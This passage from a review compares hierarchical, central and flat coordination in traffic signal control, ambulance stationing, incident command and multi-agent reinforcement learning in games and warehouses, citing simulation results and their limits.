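Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, combined this with max-pressure in a simulation of central Barcelona. The network had more than 1,500 road links, which they divided into three regions. The upper level set the greens at the boundaries, while other junctions followed max-pressure or kept fixed timings. This is central control of the gates with flat control inside, since the upper level assigns no goals to the interior junctions. The table shows changes in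 total travel time relative to fixed timings throughout:

| Design | Medium demand (251,000 trips) | High demand (316,000 trips) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure at all eligible junctions | −10.6% | −0.2% |
| Max-pressure at a selected quarter of them | −18.8% | −3.4% |
| Perimeter control alone | −0.5% | −7.6% |
| Perimeter control and max-pressure at all | −17.2% | −16.3% |
| Perimeter control and max-pressure at the selected quarter | −16.6% | −15.6% |

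At medium demand, perimeter control did little by itself, and adding it to max-pressure at the selected quarter of junctions made the result slightly worse. At high demand, the combination saved about twice as much travel time as perimeter control alone. Max-pressure used the roads more efficiently, which let more vehicles into the network at once. At high demand, these extra vehicles worsened congestion unless perimeter control held them back at the gates.

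Installing controllers at only the selected quarter of junctions also worked better than installing them at every junction when there was no perimeter control. In this case the researchers did the planning before the simulation, using results from the fixed-timing runs to choose the junctions. Their selection formula and perimeter settings needed different values for each level of demand, and the controllers received perfect traffic data. A city with changing demand and faulty detectors would probably gain less.

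Holding vehicles back does not always make them worse off. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) reports a simulation in which gating raised average flow from 581 to 662 vehicles per hour and average speed from 26 to 30 kilometres per hour, and shortened queues at the boundary at peak times. A district that keeps moving can admit waiting vehicles sooner. In Barcelona, however, vehicles spent more time on some roads just outside the gates.

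Elouni, Abdelghaffar and Rakha (2021), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, found that a good local controller could outperform gating. In a simulated grid based on downtown Washington, D.C., their controller reduced average travel time by 21 to 41 percent relative to three others, each tested with and without gating. Abdelghaffar and Rakha (2019) had introduced the method in *A Novel Decentralized Game-Theoretic Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*. It treats the phases at one junction as players in a bargaining game, where each phase can keep or change its light and the rewards depend on queue lengths.

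The Washington network suited gating because congestion was evenly spread and the relation between density and flow was clear. Gating also needs well-chosen boundary junctions and roads long enough to hold the waiting vehicles. Unlike the conventional controllers in the comparison, the bargaining controller could change phases in any order without a fixed cycle, which may explain its advantage. Elouni and colleagues did not test whether adding gates would further improve the bargaining controller.

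An upper level can also supply information without issuing commands. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Liu and Gayah in which each junction receives the average density of the protected district. When the density is too high, the junction lowers the pressure of movements that lead into the district. It still selects its own phase, and the design retains Varaiya's guarantee. The district-wide measurement may therefore matter more than central control of the gates.

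### Learned controllers

Some controllers learn by trial and error in simulation instead of following rules that engineers wrote. RESCO is a standard benchmark for comparing them. According to *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benchmark includes popular learning methods and conventional baselines such as fixed timings and max-pressure.

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, used RESCO to compare several designs with and without incidents that block lanes. The independent learners exchange no information. MPLight adds limited information about neighbouring roads through queue pressure, and all its junctions share one learned policy. FMA2C, the feudal design, is a true hierarchy in which regional managers learn to set goals for the junctions below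 them. The "greedy" rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

The table gives average travel times in seconds, first in normal traffic and then with two incidents per simulated hour:

| Controller | 16-junction grid | Cologne, 3 junctions | Cologne, 8 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 115 / 129 | 295 / 309 |
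| Max-pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 92 / 108 | 551 / 551 |
| Greedy rule | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 85 / 93 | 302 / 334 |
| Independent learners (IDQN) | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 86 / 102 | 243 / 263 |
| Neighbour information (MPLight) | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 99 / 107 | 285 / 307 |
| Feudal learners (FMA2C) | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 98 / 109 | 253 / 282 |

These travel times give little support to Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchical methods tend to be more stable and adaptable in large, irregular networks. The independent learners were faster than the feudal ones in Ingolstadt, the largest network, both with and without incidents. The feudal design had the best times among the learners only in the smallest network, where fixed timings were faster still. But the figures come from each learner's best stretch of training, so they don't show how unstable some of the learners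 were.

Further tests in Ingolstadt gave mixed results. When learners trained in normal traffic faced incidents without further training, travel time was 11 percent above the training level for the independent learners and 40 percent above it for the feudal ones. When learning continued after the incidents began, the feudal learners' travel time settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule, while the independent learners' times fluctuated heavily. This second result is the best evidence for the hierarchy, but the feudal learners trained for 1,400 simulated hours in each phase and the independent learners for only 100.

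The feudal design may struggle partly because its regions are fixed. Ma and Wu (2022), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control*, argue that fixed regions cannot follow changing traffic. Their newer version redraws the regions according to traffic flow, and it achieved shorter travel times and queues than several leading methods on a synthetic grid and networks from three cities. Nguyen and colleagues tested Ma and Wu's earlier design, so their results do not show how the newer one would perform during incidents.

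Max-pressure's result in Ingolstadt shows the risk of relying on a theorem outside its assumptions. Choosing phases at random gave an average of 327 seconds in normal traffic, far below max-pressure's 551. Nguyen and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but coordination may not be the only problem, since max-pressure also did badly at a single junction in *LightSim* (2026). With demand equal to capacity, a learned controller had queues 5.6 times smaller than max-pressure and 2.7 times smaller than fixed timings. A plausible explanation is that max-pressure changes phases often and loses time at each change.

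There is less evidence on failed sensors and lost messages than on blocked roads. Nguyen and colleagues review methods that train with missing data, combine several learned policies, or switch to a fixed cycle when observations become unreliable. These methods are meant to make a given controller more robust, not to compare a hierarchy with a flat team during the same failure. Al Asif and colleagues report that a 2026 version of max-pressure stays stable when only some vehicles transmit their positions, as long as observations arrive often enough from every movement. If none arrive from a congested movement for a long time, the stability guarantee can fail, and a planner that relied on the same vehicles would also miss the queue.

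## Emergency response in simulation and in practice

An ambulance service has to position its vehicles before anyone calls, whereas a signal controller reacts to vehicles that have already arrived. Once a call comes in, most services send the nearest free ambulance, because callers seldom know how serious an injury is and dispatchers usually assign a vehicle within 5 to 10 seconds. Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems*, therefore argue that planning should happen between calls, when idle ambulances can move to cover gaps. In this stationing problem, the planner chooses a depot for each ambulance to wait at, so that the mean response time to future calls is as short as possible.

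### Three ways to search for a plan

Twenty ambulances can be assigned to 30 depots, each with room for one vehicle, in 30!/10!, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵, ways. A central search considers the whole fleet at once, so in principle it can find plans in which several ambulances move together, but in a real city it takes too long to find a good one.

Under the flat approach, each ambulance searches only its own 30 options. It has to predict what the other 19 ambulances will do, and the prediction must be quick to compute because the search repeats it thousands of times.

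The hierarchical approach divides the city into regions, and an upper level decides how many ambulances each region gets. With five regions, each with four ambulances and six depots, each region has 6!/2! = 360 possible arrangements, so five separate searches cover 1,800 options in total. The regional choices can combine into about 6 trillion citywide plans (360⁵), a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements. The search is fast because it ignores the others, some of which may be better.

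### The Nashville planner step by step

Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities*, simulated such a hierarchy with data from Nashville, Tennessee, which had 26 ambulances and 35 depots. Their planner works as follows:

1. A clustering algorithm groups 47,862 past incidents by location and so divides the city into five, six or seven regions.
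2. The upper level gives each region, busiest first, enough ambulances to keep up with its expected calls.
3. It hands out the remaining ambulances one at a time, each to the region where one more would most reduce the estimated waiting time.
4. In each region, the lower level generates 50 random sequences of future calls. It runs 1,000 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search on each, a method that simulates possible moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. It then picks the move with the best average result.
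5. The planner repeats the process after every incident, or after an hour without one.

Step 3 requires estimating waiting times before the lower level has chosen any depots. Pettet and colleagues tried two methods. The first is a standard queueing formula that uses the call rate, the number of ambulances and the average time per incident, but not where the ambulances wait. The second is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and is trained on simulated responses that include driving and hospital trips.

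With the random forest, step 3 can depart from the global objective of minimising the citywide mean response time, because it compares regional averages without weighting them by the number of calls. Suppose one more ambulance would cut the average response by 1.5 minutes in a region with 10 calls a day, or by 0.8 minutes in a region with 40. Step 3 would choose the first region and save 15 minutes a day in total, although choosing the second would save 32. A city might still prefer the first for fairness.

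The subordinate agents in this hierarchy are the regional searches, which choose the ambulances' depots. Both levels are parts of one program. The nearest free ambulance answers each call, whatever its region, so an ambulance's region affects only where it waits. Dispatching across regions limits the harm from a poor allocation, because ambulances from neighbouring regions can cover a shortage. It also makes the lower level's forecasts less accurate, because each regional search simulates only the calls from its own region.

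### What the upper level added

The main baseline was static placement, in which every ambulance keeps the same depot throughout. Pettet and colleagues describe this as close to what cities do now. They set the starting positions with their own upper level, so the baseline was a reasonably good one. The table shows how much the planner reduced the mean response time when it used the queueing formula:

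| Condition | Saving over static placement | Saving over the lower level alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 7.5 seconds (lower level only) | Not tested |
| Shifting demand | 21.6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Three ambulances out of service | About 82 seconds | About 22 seconds |

Under steady demand, the 75th-percentile response time fell by about 71 seconds, far more than the mean did. Some of the quicker responses probably became slower. To simulate shifting demand, the researchers added surges of two to five times the usual call rate, for instance around the stadium on football days. Most of the gain came from moving ambulances within regions, and about a seventh came from the upper level.

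The upper level mattered more when ambulances were out of service. This makes sense because a breakdown can leave one region short, and only the upper level can send ambulances from another.

In a further test with realistic road travel times, the random forest version saved about 23 seconds over static placement and 6 seconds over the queueing version, when each used its best number of regions. With five regions, the queueing version did better.

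These experiments compare a hierarchy with static placement and with its own lower level, but not with a flat planner. The failures they tested were eight-hour losses of ambulances. Nobody disabled the planner, delayed its data or cut off a region, so the experiments do not test the weakness that critics of hierarchies worry about most. The planner needed about 180 seconds per decision, but dispatch could continue in the meantime because sending the nearest ambulance requires no planning.

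### The flat planner

A year earlier, Pettet and colleagues had tested a mostly flat planner on the same city. Each of the 26 ambulances searched for its own best depot, assuming either that the others would stay where they were or that they would follow a simple rule based on call rates. It then sent its ranked options to a central filter. The filter approved the highest-scoring move, removed any options that this made impossible, and repeated the process until every ambulance had a destination.

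The filter prevents two ambulances from being sent to the same parking bay, but it doesn't recalculate the scores after each award. If covering the same gap is the top choice for two ambulances, one gets its preferred depot and the other may go to the depot next door. Awarding moves one at a time can therefore miss the best joint plan, as it did for the two responders in the contract-net example.

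The test used 2,728 traffic accidents from January 2019. When the ambulances knew all future calls in advance, their searches clearly beat a rule that spread the fleet according to past call rates. The searches worked better when each ambulance assumed the others would stay put than when it used the more elaborate guess. With realistic forecasts, both the search and the rule improved on static placement, but the search was more sensitive to its settings. The search also required more driving in the test with perfect knowledge, where each ambulance travelled 2 to 4 miles on average whenever the fleet rearranged itself, compared with less than a mile under the better versions of the rule.

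The researchers intended the flat planner partly for disasters in which communication fails. Ambulances can do most of the computing on board and need to communicate only occasionally. However, the filter still depends on messages from them, and the experiments did not include lost messages. In the later paper on the hierarchy, Pettet and colleagues argue that city ambulances normally have reliable networks, so a method that leaves shared information unused gives up performance for little benefit. Their argument is fair for ordinary days but weaker for an earthquake, when those networks may fail.

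*Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, an overview by the same research group, reports that flat planning gave faster responses than central planning and that the hierarchy gave faster responses still. The experiments behind the two planners do not include these comparisons, so the ranking is a conjecture, though a plausible one for a city with good communications. The overview also notes that the hierarchy depends more on communication within each region and scales less well than the flat planner.

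### Learned successors

Three minutes per decision is a long time when a call arrives about every eight minutes, as in the Nashville data used by Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (2024). They kept the two levels but replaced the searches with neural networks trained on simulated calls. The new planner took 0.22 seconds per decision.

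It also responded slightly faster than the search-based hierarchy, by 5 seconds on average with five regions and 13 seconds with seven. The average response took about 4.8 minutes. In Seattle, it was 10 seconds faster. Errors of up to about 20 percent in the predicted travel times and call rates made little difference.

Learning may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers also changed the upper level in other ways. It now weights each region by its call rate, which removes the problem with quiet regions described above. It moves ambulances between regions only when forecast call rates change, and at most once an hour, while the older planner replanned after every incident.

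The study also includes a rare comparison between central and hierarchical control. When Sivagnanam and colleagues trained one network to station ambulances across all of Nashville, responses were 66 seconds slower than under the hierarchy. This large gap may mostly reflect the difficulty of training. Training took about a day for a region with eight or fewer depots and up to 14 days for a larger region, and the whole city has 36 depots. The result supports dividing the learning problem, but a better central method might close the gap.

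The choice of algorithm affected response times even more than the division into regions did. The researchers gave an older learning method the same upper level as the search-based planner, but its responses still averaged more than 450 seconds, about 50 percent longer than those of their own design.

Demand was low relative to fleet size in both cities. In Nashville, an average of between two and three of the 26 ambulances were busy at a time, counting only the 20 minutes that the simulation allows for treatment on the scene. The Seattle data came from traffic collisions and contained about one incident an hour for 25 ambulances, a fleet size that the researchers had to assume. With so many ambulances idle, it matters little if the planner misplaces one. In three of the nine Seattle scenarios, simpler policies did better than the search-based hierarchy.

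More recent work has not settled on hierarchies. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) trains a central controller that handles dispatch and stationing together. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) also uses central optimisation, and its controller may keep a call waiting if that helps the fleet as a whole, rather than always sending the nearest free ambulance. IIT Kanpur's project page *Adaptive Routing* reports that decentralised learned dispatch comes close to the central optimum in a wide range of conditions, but gives no figures.

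*Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane and Emergency Vehicle Corridor* (2026) describes a two-level system for clearing traffic out of an ambulance's way. Every 2.5 seconds, a planner with data on all the connected cars assigns each one a role: yield left, yield right or carry on. Each car adjusts its own movement every half second, using information about vehicles within 30 metres, so it can react to a braking neighbour without waiting for the planner.

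### Simulated disasters

Large emergencies make coordination harder because several services share the work, and roads may be blocked or radios may fail. RoboCup Rescue, a long-running programming competition, simulates a city after an earthquake. Fire brigades, ambulance teams and police units see only what is near them and can send only a limited number of messages. Some scenarios include command centres that can pass on information, and competitors decide whether to use them as planners. The competition ranks whole programs, which also differ in how they choose routes and predict fires, so a winning team's command structure may not be the reason it won.

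*Intelligent Decision Support for Centralized Coordination during Emergency Response* (2011) uses simulations to compare a central optimiser with the way aid organisations usually coordinate. The optimiser did better, but the comparison changes two things at once. It puts one decision-maker in charge and also replaces human procedures with mathematical optimisation.

*Centralized Ambulance Diversion Policy Using Rolling-Horizon Optimization Framework to Minimize Patient Tardiness* separates these effects better. Ambulance diversion is when a crowded emergency department temporarily turns ambulances away. In a simulation of Seoul's hospitals, central optimisation reduced patients' delays more than optimisation by each hospital alone, and much of the total improvement came from centralisation. But the central model also shared information about current and expected conditions between hospitals,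 so hospitals that shared the same information but made their own decisions might have achieved part of the gain. None of these disaster and hospital studies isolates the effect of a hierarchy with standing roles.

### How the Incident Command System assigns roles

Field evidence on software that decides where ambulances wait is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review, found five studies of dispatch support, one of them a randomised trial. They covered questions such as which calls to answer first, but none examined where ambulances should wait. There is much more experience with human command, especially the Incident Command System, which California's fire agencies developed after a disastrous fire season in 1970.

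The first officer to arrive takes command and is responsible for everything. As more crews come, the commander hands over functions such as operations, planning and logistics, but fills only the positions that the incident needs. The head of operations can create divisions, which cover areas, and groups, which do one kind of work. A division supervisor whose role is to hold the eastern flank of a wildfire decides how to use the crews there.

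Traditional guidance gives each supervisor three to seven subordinates, ideally five. At that ratio, one commander can direct five crews personally, while 25 crews need five supervisors between them and the commander. When crews leave, their supervisors' positions close and the remaining duties return to the level above. Commanders set new objectives for each operational period, often 12 or 24 hours, so most roles last far longer than those in the Nashville simulations.

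In *The Incident Command System* (2001), Bigley and Roberts studied how one fire department could respond flexibly to volatile emergencies while using such a bureaucratic system. They found that this was possible partly because people could change the system's structure quickly. Officers added positions as they learned what an incident required, and moved people between roles when needs changed. If an approach failed, they could pull back and try a new one.

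A person with the right expertise could also make the critical decisions for a time without any change in formal rank, even if someone more senior was present. Crews had some freedom to improvise, as long as their actions fitted the overall aim and did not endanger others. This resembles mixed control. Bigley and Roberts also stressed officers' efforts to keep a shared picture of the incident, for example by briefing whoever took over from them.

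The study explains how a hierarchy can adapt, but it does not measure how much better the department performed than it would have under another system. Its subjects had also trained together and knew the structure well. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) draws on the work of search and rescue teams in nine disasters. It concludes that the Incident Command System works best when its users belong to a community and the demands are routine for them, and less well when many unfamiliar groups and volunteers take part. The benefit of assigned roles may therefore depend on everyone already knowing what each role involves.

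### When command lost contact or slowed the response

London's ambulance dispatch system collapsed in 1992 after its central software lost track of the fleet. The software needed almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability. As errors accumulated, it sent the wrong vehicles and produced a growing list of warnings for staff to deal with, which slowed the response further. The system was closer to central control than to a hierarchy, since the software chose vehicles for individual calls.

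The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 disrupted a human hierarchy. According to the 9/11 Commission's report, fire chiefs had to abandon their main command post when the South Tower fell. Chiefs in the North Tower ordered their crews out without knowing that the other tower had collapsed. Some firefighters never heard the order because their radios did not work in the building, they were using another channel, or they had no radio. Others heard it from officers who repeated it to everyone they met on the stairs.

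After a bomb exploded at Manchester's arena in 2017, the command structure kept working but delayed help. A fire service liaison officer feared that armed attackers were still there and told crews to gather about three miles away, including some who had heard the explosion from a station half a mile from the arena. Firefighters reached the scene more than two hours after the attack. Crews free to choose might have arrived within minutes, but they would have gone into serious danger if the officer's fear had been correct.

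Responses with little central planning can also succeed. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from lower Manhattan without a prior plan for such an evacuation. The Coast Guard called for boats and helped direct them, so the response was not completely flat.

Cases like these can show how a failure happened, but not how often each design fails, because investigators write long reports about disasters and seldom about the days when a dispatcher prevented a mistake. The designs are also hard to compare because real emergencies do not hold the task and the people constant, as the laboratory experiments on communication networks do. The radio problems in the North Tower would also have hampered a flat team that relied on messages, and nobody can test whether such a team would have saved more people.

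Before-and-after studies have a similar problem, because other conditions can change between the two periods. *Centralized Ambulance Destination Determination* (Bains, Breyre and colleagues, 2021) examined a San Francisco pilot in which a physician and a paramedic supervisor directed ambulances to hospitals to prevent too many from arriving at the same one together. The six-week baseline period began on 17 March 2020, the day the city's first pandemic stay-at-home order took effect, when demand for ambulances and hospital beds was changing for reasons unrelated to the pilot. Switching central direction on and off in randomly chosen weeks would give a much clearer estimate of its effect.

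## Learned hierarchies in games and warehouses

Researchers can run a computer game or a simulated warehouse thousands of times under the same rules, which they can't do with a real emergency. The agents in these tests use reinforcement learning, as the feudal traffic signals and the newer ambulance planner did. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward over time.

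In a typical learned hierarchy, a manager gives each worker a subgoal and keeps it in place for c time steps. Let r(t) be the reward that the team earns at step t under the global objective. The manager's reward for the subgoals it sets at step t is

R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+c−1).

Workers earn a separate reward for meeting their subgoals. If worker i is at xᵢ(t) and its subgoal is to reach a place gᵢ, its reward can be

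wᵢ(t) = −|xᵢ(t) − gᵢ|,

which rises towards zero as the worker gets closer. This is hierarchical control with the manager as planner, because the workers choose their own movements.

Dayan and Hinton introduced feudal reinforcement learning, a method for a single agent, in the early 1990s. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), it speeds up learning by using several levels of manager, each with a more abstract view of the world than the one below. FeUdal Networks (2017) has only two levels, a manager and a worker. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gives one manager several workers that act at the same time and see different things.

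### One cycle of training

In one of Ahilan and Dayan's games, a "listener" has to reach one of 12 coloured landmarks but does not know which. A "speaker" can see the right colour but cannot move. The researchers made the speaker the manager, and training then works as follows:

1. The speaker sees the target's colour and names a landmark, for example the red one.
2. It repeats this message for 8 steps, about a third of a 25-step game.
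3. At each step, the listener moves and earns a reward based on its distance from the red landmark, even if the true target is blue.
4. The speaker earns a reward based on the listener's distance from the true target.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts both policies, so the listener gets better at going where the speaker sends it, and the speaker gets better at choosing where to send it.

For the first 10,000 games, only the listener learned, while the speaker named landmarks roughly at random. By game 100,000, the speaker named the right one every time.

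The hierarchy scored −7.8 on average, where zero would be perfect. Two flat teams, in which both agents received the team's reward, scored −16.0 and −19.3. The better of these had used both agents' observations during training. Simply heading for the middle of the landmarks scored −19.6. The better flat team matched the hierarchy with only three landmarks but fell further behind as the researchers added landmarks or listeners.

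The comparison gave the hierarchy an advantage, because Ahilan and Dayan fixed in advance which landmark each of the manager's messages referred to, while the flat teams had to work out a code for themselves. Some of the hierarchy's gain may therefore come from not having to learn a code.

### Why a hierarchy can learn faster

A manager that sets subgoals every 10 steps makes 100 decisions in a 1,000-step game, so fewer decisions separate a good one from its reward. Splitting each choice between manager and worker also leaves fewer options to explore. In a warehouse with 1,276 item locations, a worker that chooses freely must consider all of them. If the manager first picks one of 22 equal zones and the worker then picks a location inside it, they consider 22 zones and 58 locations, or 80 options in total.

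Subgoals also help assign credit. If ten agents all receive the team's reward, each agent's reward depends largely on what the other nine did. A worker rewarded for reaching its own subgoal gets more direct feedback on whether its actions worked.

### How learned hierarchies fail

The manager has to learn about workers that are still learning. Early in training, it may choose a good subgoal, but the worker may fail to reach it. The manager can then undervalue that subgoal and stop choosing it before the worker has learned to reach it. Training the workers first reduces this problem. In Ahilan and Dayan's game, holding each subgoal for several steps mattered even more. When the speaker could change its message at every step, the hierarchy did only about as well as the better flat team.

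Workers can also meet a subgoal without achieving its purpose. If the speaker sends a listener to the wrong landmark, the listener still earns full reward for going there. A warehouse robot rewarded for reaching an aisle might stop at the entrance and block other traffic.

Rewarding workers directly for results in the game can cause the opposite problem, making them ignore the manager. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten agents in a foraging game. Eating food earns an agent a reward, while delivering food to a fixed spot makes the game last longer, so all agents can earn more later. In their method, workers earn a reward based on how far the manager's results exceed its prediction.

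In the hardest version, this hierarchy scored 1,168. When the workers also received the reward for eating, the score fell to 381, and when they received only that reward, it was 375. All three designs had a manager, so the difference came from how the workers' rewards related to the manager's aims. The flat learners also settled for eating. But in the easiest version the mixed reward scored highest, and in a second game, where robots explore a grid, all three designs did about equally well.

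Another failure occurs when agents that should have different roles all take the same one. Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), in *R3DM*, give the example of two firefighting drones that start with similar views. If each drone infers its role from what it has seen so far, both may take the same role and fly to the same fire. They saw something similar in StarCraft II, a battle game that researchers often use to test multi-agent methods. Under an earlier method called ACORM, agents began a battle in distinct roles, but 20 steps later they were all attacking together, and they lost. Goel and colleagues added a reward for roles that lead to different future behaviour. With their method, one agent lured three enemies away while the rest split into two groups, and the team won.

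Agents can also choose new roles too often or too rarely. In RODE, a role-learning method from 2020, the interval between role choices strongly affected results, and intervals of 5 or 7 steps usually worked well. Fixed groups can also lower performance. When Marzi and colleagues stopped regrouping seven exploring robots as they moved, the score fell from 121 to 82, below the 96 achieved with a single manager and no groups.

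### Learned roles without a manager

Some methods let agents learn roles without anyone assigning them. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), roles emerge during training, and agents with similar roles share what they learn and specialise in particular parts of the task. *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) first learns what each action does to the game and groups actions with similar effects. Each group becomes the set of actions available to one role. In a battle of 6 agents against 24 enemies, the three roles were attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away.

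Every few steps, each agent picks a role using its own observations and a selection rule that all the agents share. No agent has authority over another, so this is flat control with roles. Information about the whole battle is available only during training.

RODE had the best results on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps. To find out why, Wang, Gupta and colleagues kept the two-level structure but let every role use every action. Performance fell to about that of QMIX, a flat method without roles. Limiting roles to random groups of actions did no better. The benefit came mainly from sensible limits on what each agent could do, which a designer could set without a hierarchy.

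*CORD* (2025) objects that ROMA and RODE learn roles for a fixed team, and its own method assigns roles in a way meant to work with unfamiliar teammates. But a policy that RODE learned with 6 agents still won half its battles with 18, although the added agents were the same kind of unit.

### Comparisons with well-tuned flat learners

RODE's lead shrank once researchers tuned a simpler method carefully. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapted PPO, a standard algorithm for training single agents. Their version, MAPPO, uses information about the whole game during training, but each agent then acts on its own observations, with no roles or manager. The table gives median win rates on the five hardest maps:

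| Battle | RODE | MAPPO, same amount of training | MAPPO, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 24 | 66% | 94% | 100% |
| 6 against 8 | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Mixed army (MMM2) | 90% | 52% | 91% |
| 8 against 9 | 97% | 75% | 84% |
| 27 against 30 | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Roles sped up learning on some maps, especially the one with a mixed army, but the advantage usually disappeared with more training. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little.

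Role-based methods have not regained a clear lead in more recent work. Goel and colleagues report win rates up to 20 percent higher than earlier methods, but did not compare their method with MAPPO. On a newer version of the benchmark with random starting conditions, every method they tested struggled in battles of 10 against 11. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved how flat learners divide credit for team results, and its method beat all the others it tested on the newer version, including MAPPO. Better credit assignment may therefore provide some of the benefits of a manager.

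Results in StarCraft may also not carry over to other tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested 11 methods on tasks without opponents, such as cooking and moving warehouse shelves. They found that many methods with top results in StarCraft or simulated football could do worse than standard learners on these tasks. The 11 methods included one that generates subgoals, but not ROMA or RODE. The best recent evidence for a learned manager is the foraging result from Marzi and colleagues, whose hierarchy beat MAPPO and fully independent learners, though in a game they had modified.

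### A language model in charge of learned fighters

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (June 2026), Hösch, Sestini and colleagues replaced the learned manager with a language model. They used a game in which two teams of two fight over a randomly placed zone. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of 8 seconds and loses half its progress whenever one of its fighters dies. If neither team wins within 60 seconds, the match is a draw.

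The researchers compared three teams:

- In the hierarchical team, Google's Gemma 3 27B saw the state of the whole game and gave each fighter one of four roles about twice a second: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone, or retreat for health. A separately trained policy for each role chose the fighter's movements and shots 12.5 times a second.
- The flat learners used one policy for everything. Each fighter acted on its own view of the game.
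- The third team followed a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that each fighter checks in order of priority. Fighters shared a record of who was doing what, so that only one at a time took the job of securing the zone.

Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches. The language-model team won 67.0 percent of its matches against the flat learners, who won 19.2 percent, with the rest drawn. The behaviour tree beat the flat learners by 72.2 percent to 16.8 percent. It also narrowly beat the language-model team, by 51.5 percent to 46.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

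The flat learners nevertheless had the best individual fighting record:

| | Language-model planner | Behaviour tree | Flat learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills per death | 0.90 | 0.41 | 2.07 |
| Typical damage dealt | 135 | 120 | 240 |
| Typical damage taken | 175 | 195 | 130 |
| Health pickups per match | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Wins in 90 matches against humans | 23 | 12 | 1 |

Ranking the teams by kills per death would put them in exactly the reverse order of their results against each other, so a designer who judged agents by their individual success would have picked the worst team. Kills helped only if someone then held the zone, and human opponents noticed that the flat learners preferred to shoot from a distance.

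The training rewards may explain much of this. A flat learner earned points for damage, 3 points for a kill and 10 for a win, but the algorithm discounted later rewards by 1 percent per decision. If the flat learners also made 12.5 decisions a second, a win 10 seconds away was worth about 2.8 points, less than an immediate kill. With different rewards, flat learners of the same design might have fought less and held the zone more.

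The study is therefore weak evidence that teams need a planner. The behaviour tree is flat by this report's definitions, since each fighter chose its own behaviour and none had authority over another. Like the planner, it had information about the whole game that the flat learners lacked. Its success suggests that sharing information and dividing the work mattered more than having a commander. Hösch and colleagues say that the language model removed the need for hand-written rules, but they specified in its prompt when to use each role and that only one fighter needed to be in the zone.

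The planner's team did win more matches against humans than the other two teams, and 9 of the 15 participants chose it as the most human-like. Some said it adapted to how they played, while several found the behaviour tree predictable. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that a flexible planner copes better with unfamiliar opponents.

### Picking orders in a warehouse

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues tested a learned manager on a more practical task in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022). In most of their simulated warehouses, human pickers take items off shelves and place them on robot vehicles, so a picker and a vehicle must meet at the right shelf. In the others, picking robots load whole containers onto vehicles, which take them to people at fixed stations. The global objective is the pick rate,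 the number of order lines completed per hour.

The manager assigns each free worker a zone, and the worker chooses a location within it. Standard route-finding software then guides it there. Unlike in feudal learning, the manager limits workers' choices without changing their rewards. Where people pick from the shelves, pickers and vehicles each earn 0.1 for every item they load together and lose 0.01 per time step. The manager's reward is the sum of its workers' rewards during their assignments.

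The researchers compared the hierarchy with flat learners and with rules that the warehouse company Dematic uses. They tested three learning algorithms with and without a manager, and the table shows the best of each kind:

| Warehouse | Workers | Best industry rule | Best flat learners | Best hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, people pick | 12 | 901 | 1,053 | 1,031 |
| Medium, people pick | 18 | 1,098 | 1,206 | 1,242 |
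| Large, people pick | 24 | 1,230 | 1,264 | 1,371 |
| Two linked halves, people pick | 20 | 677 | 740 | 804 |
| Small, robots pick | 12 | 52.7 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| Large, robots pick | 21 | 67.1 | 82.2 | 86.0 |

In the small warehouse with human pickers, the best flat learners were 2 percent faster than the hierarchy. The hierarchy was between 8 and 9 percent faster in the large warehouse with human pickers and in the one with two halves. This fits the idea that dividing the choice of location matters more when there are more locations.

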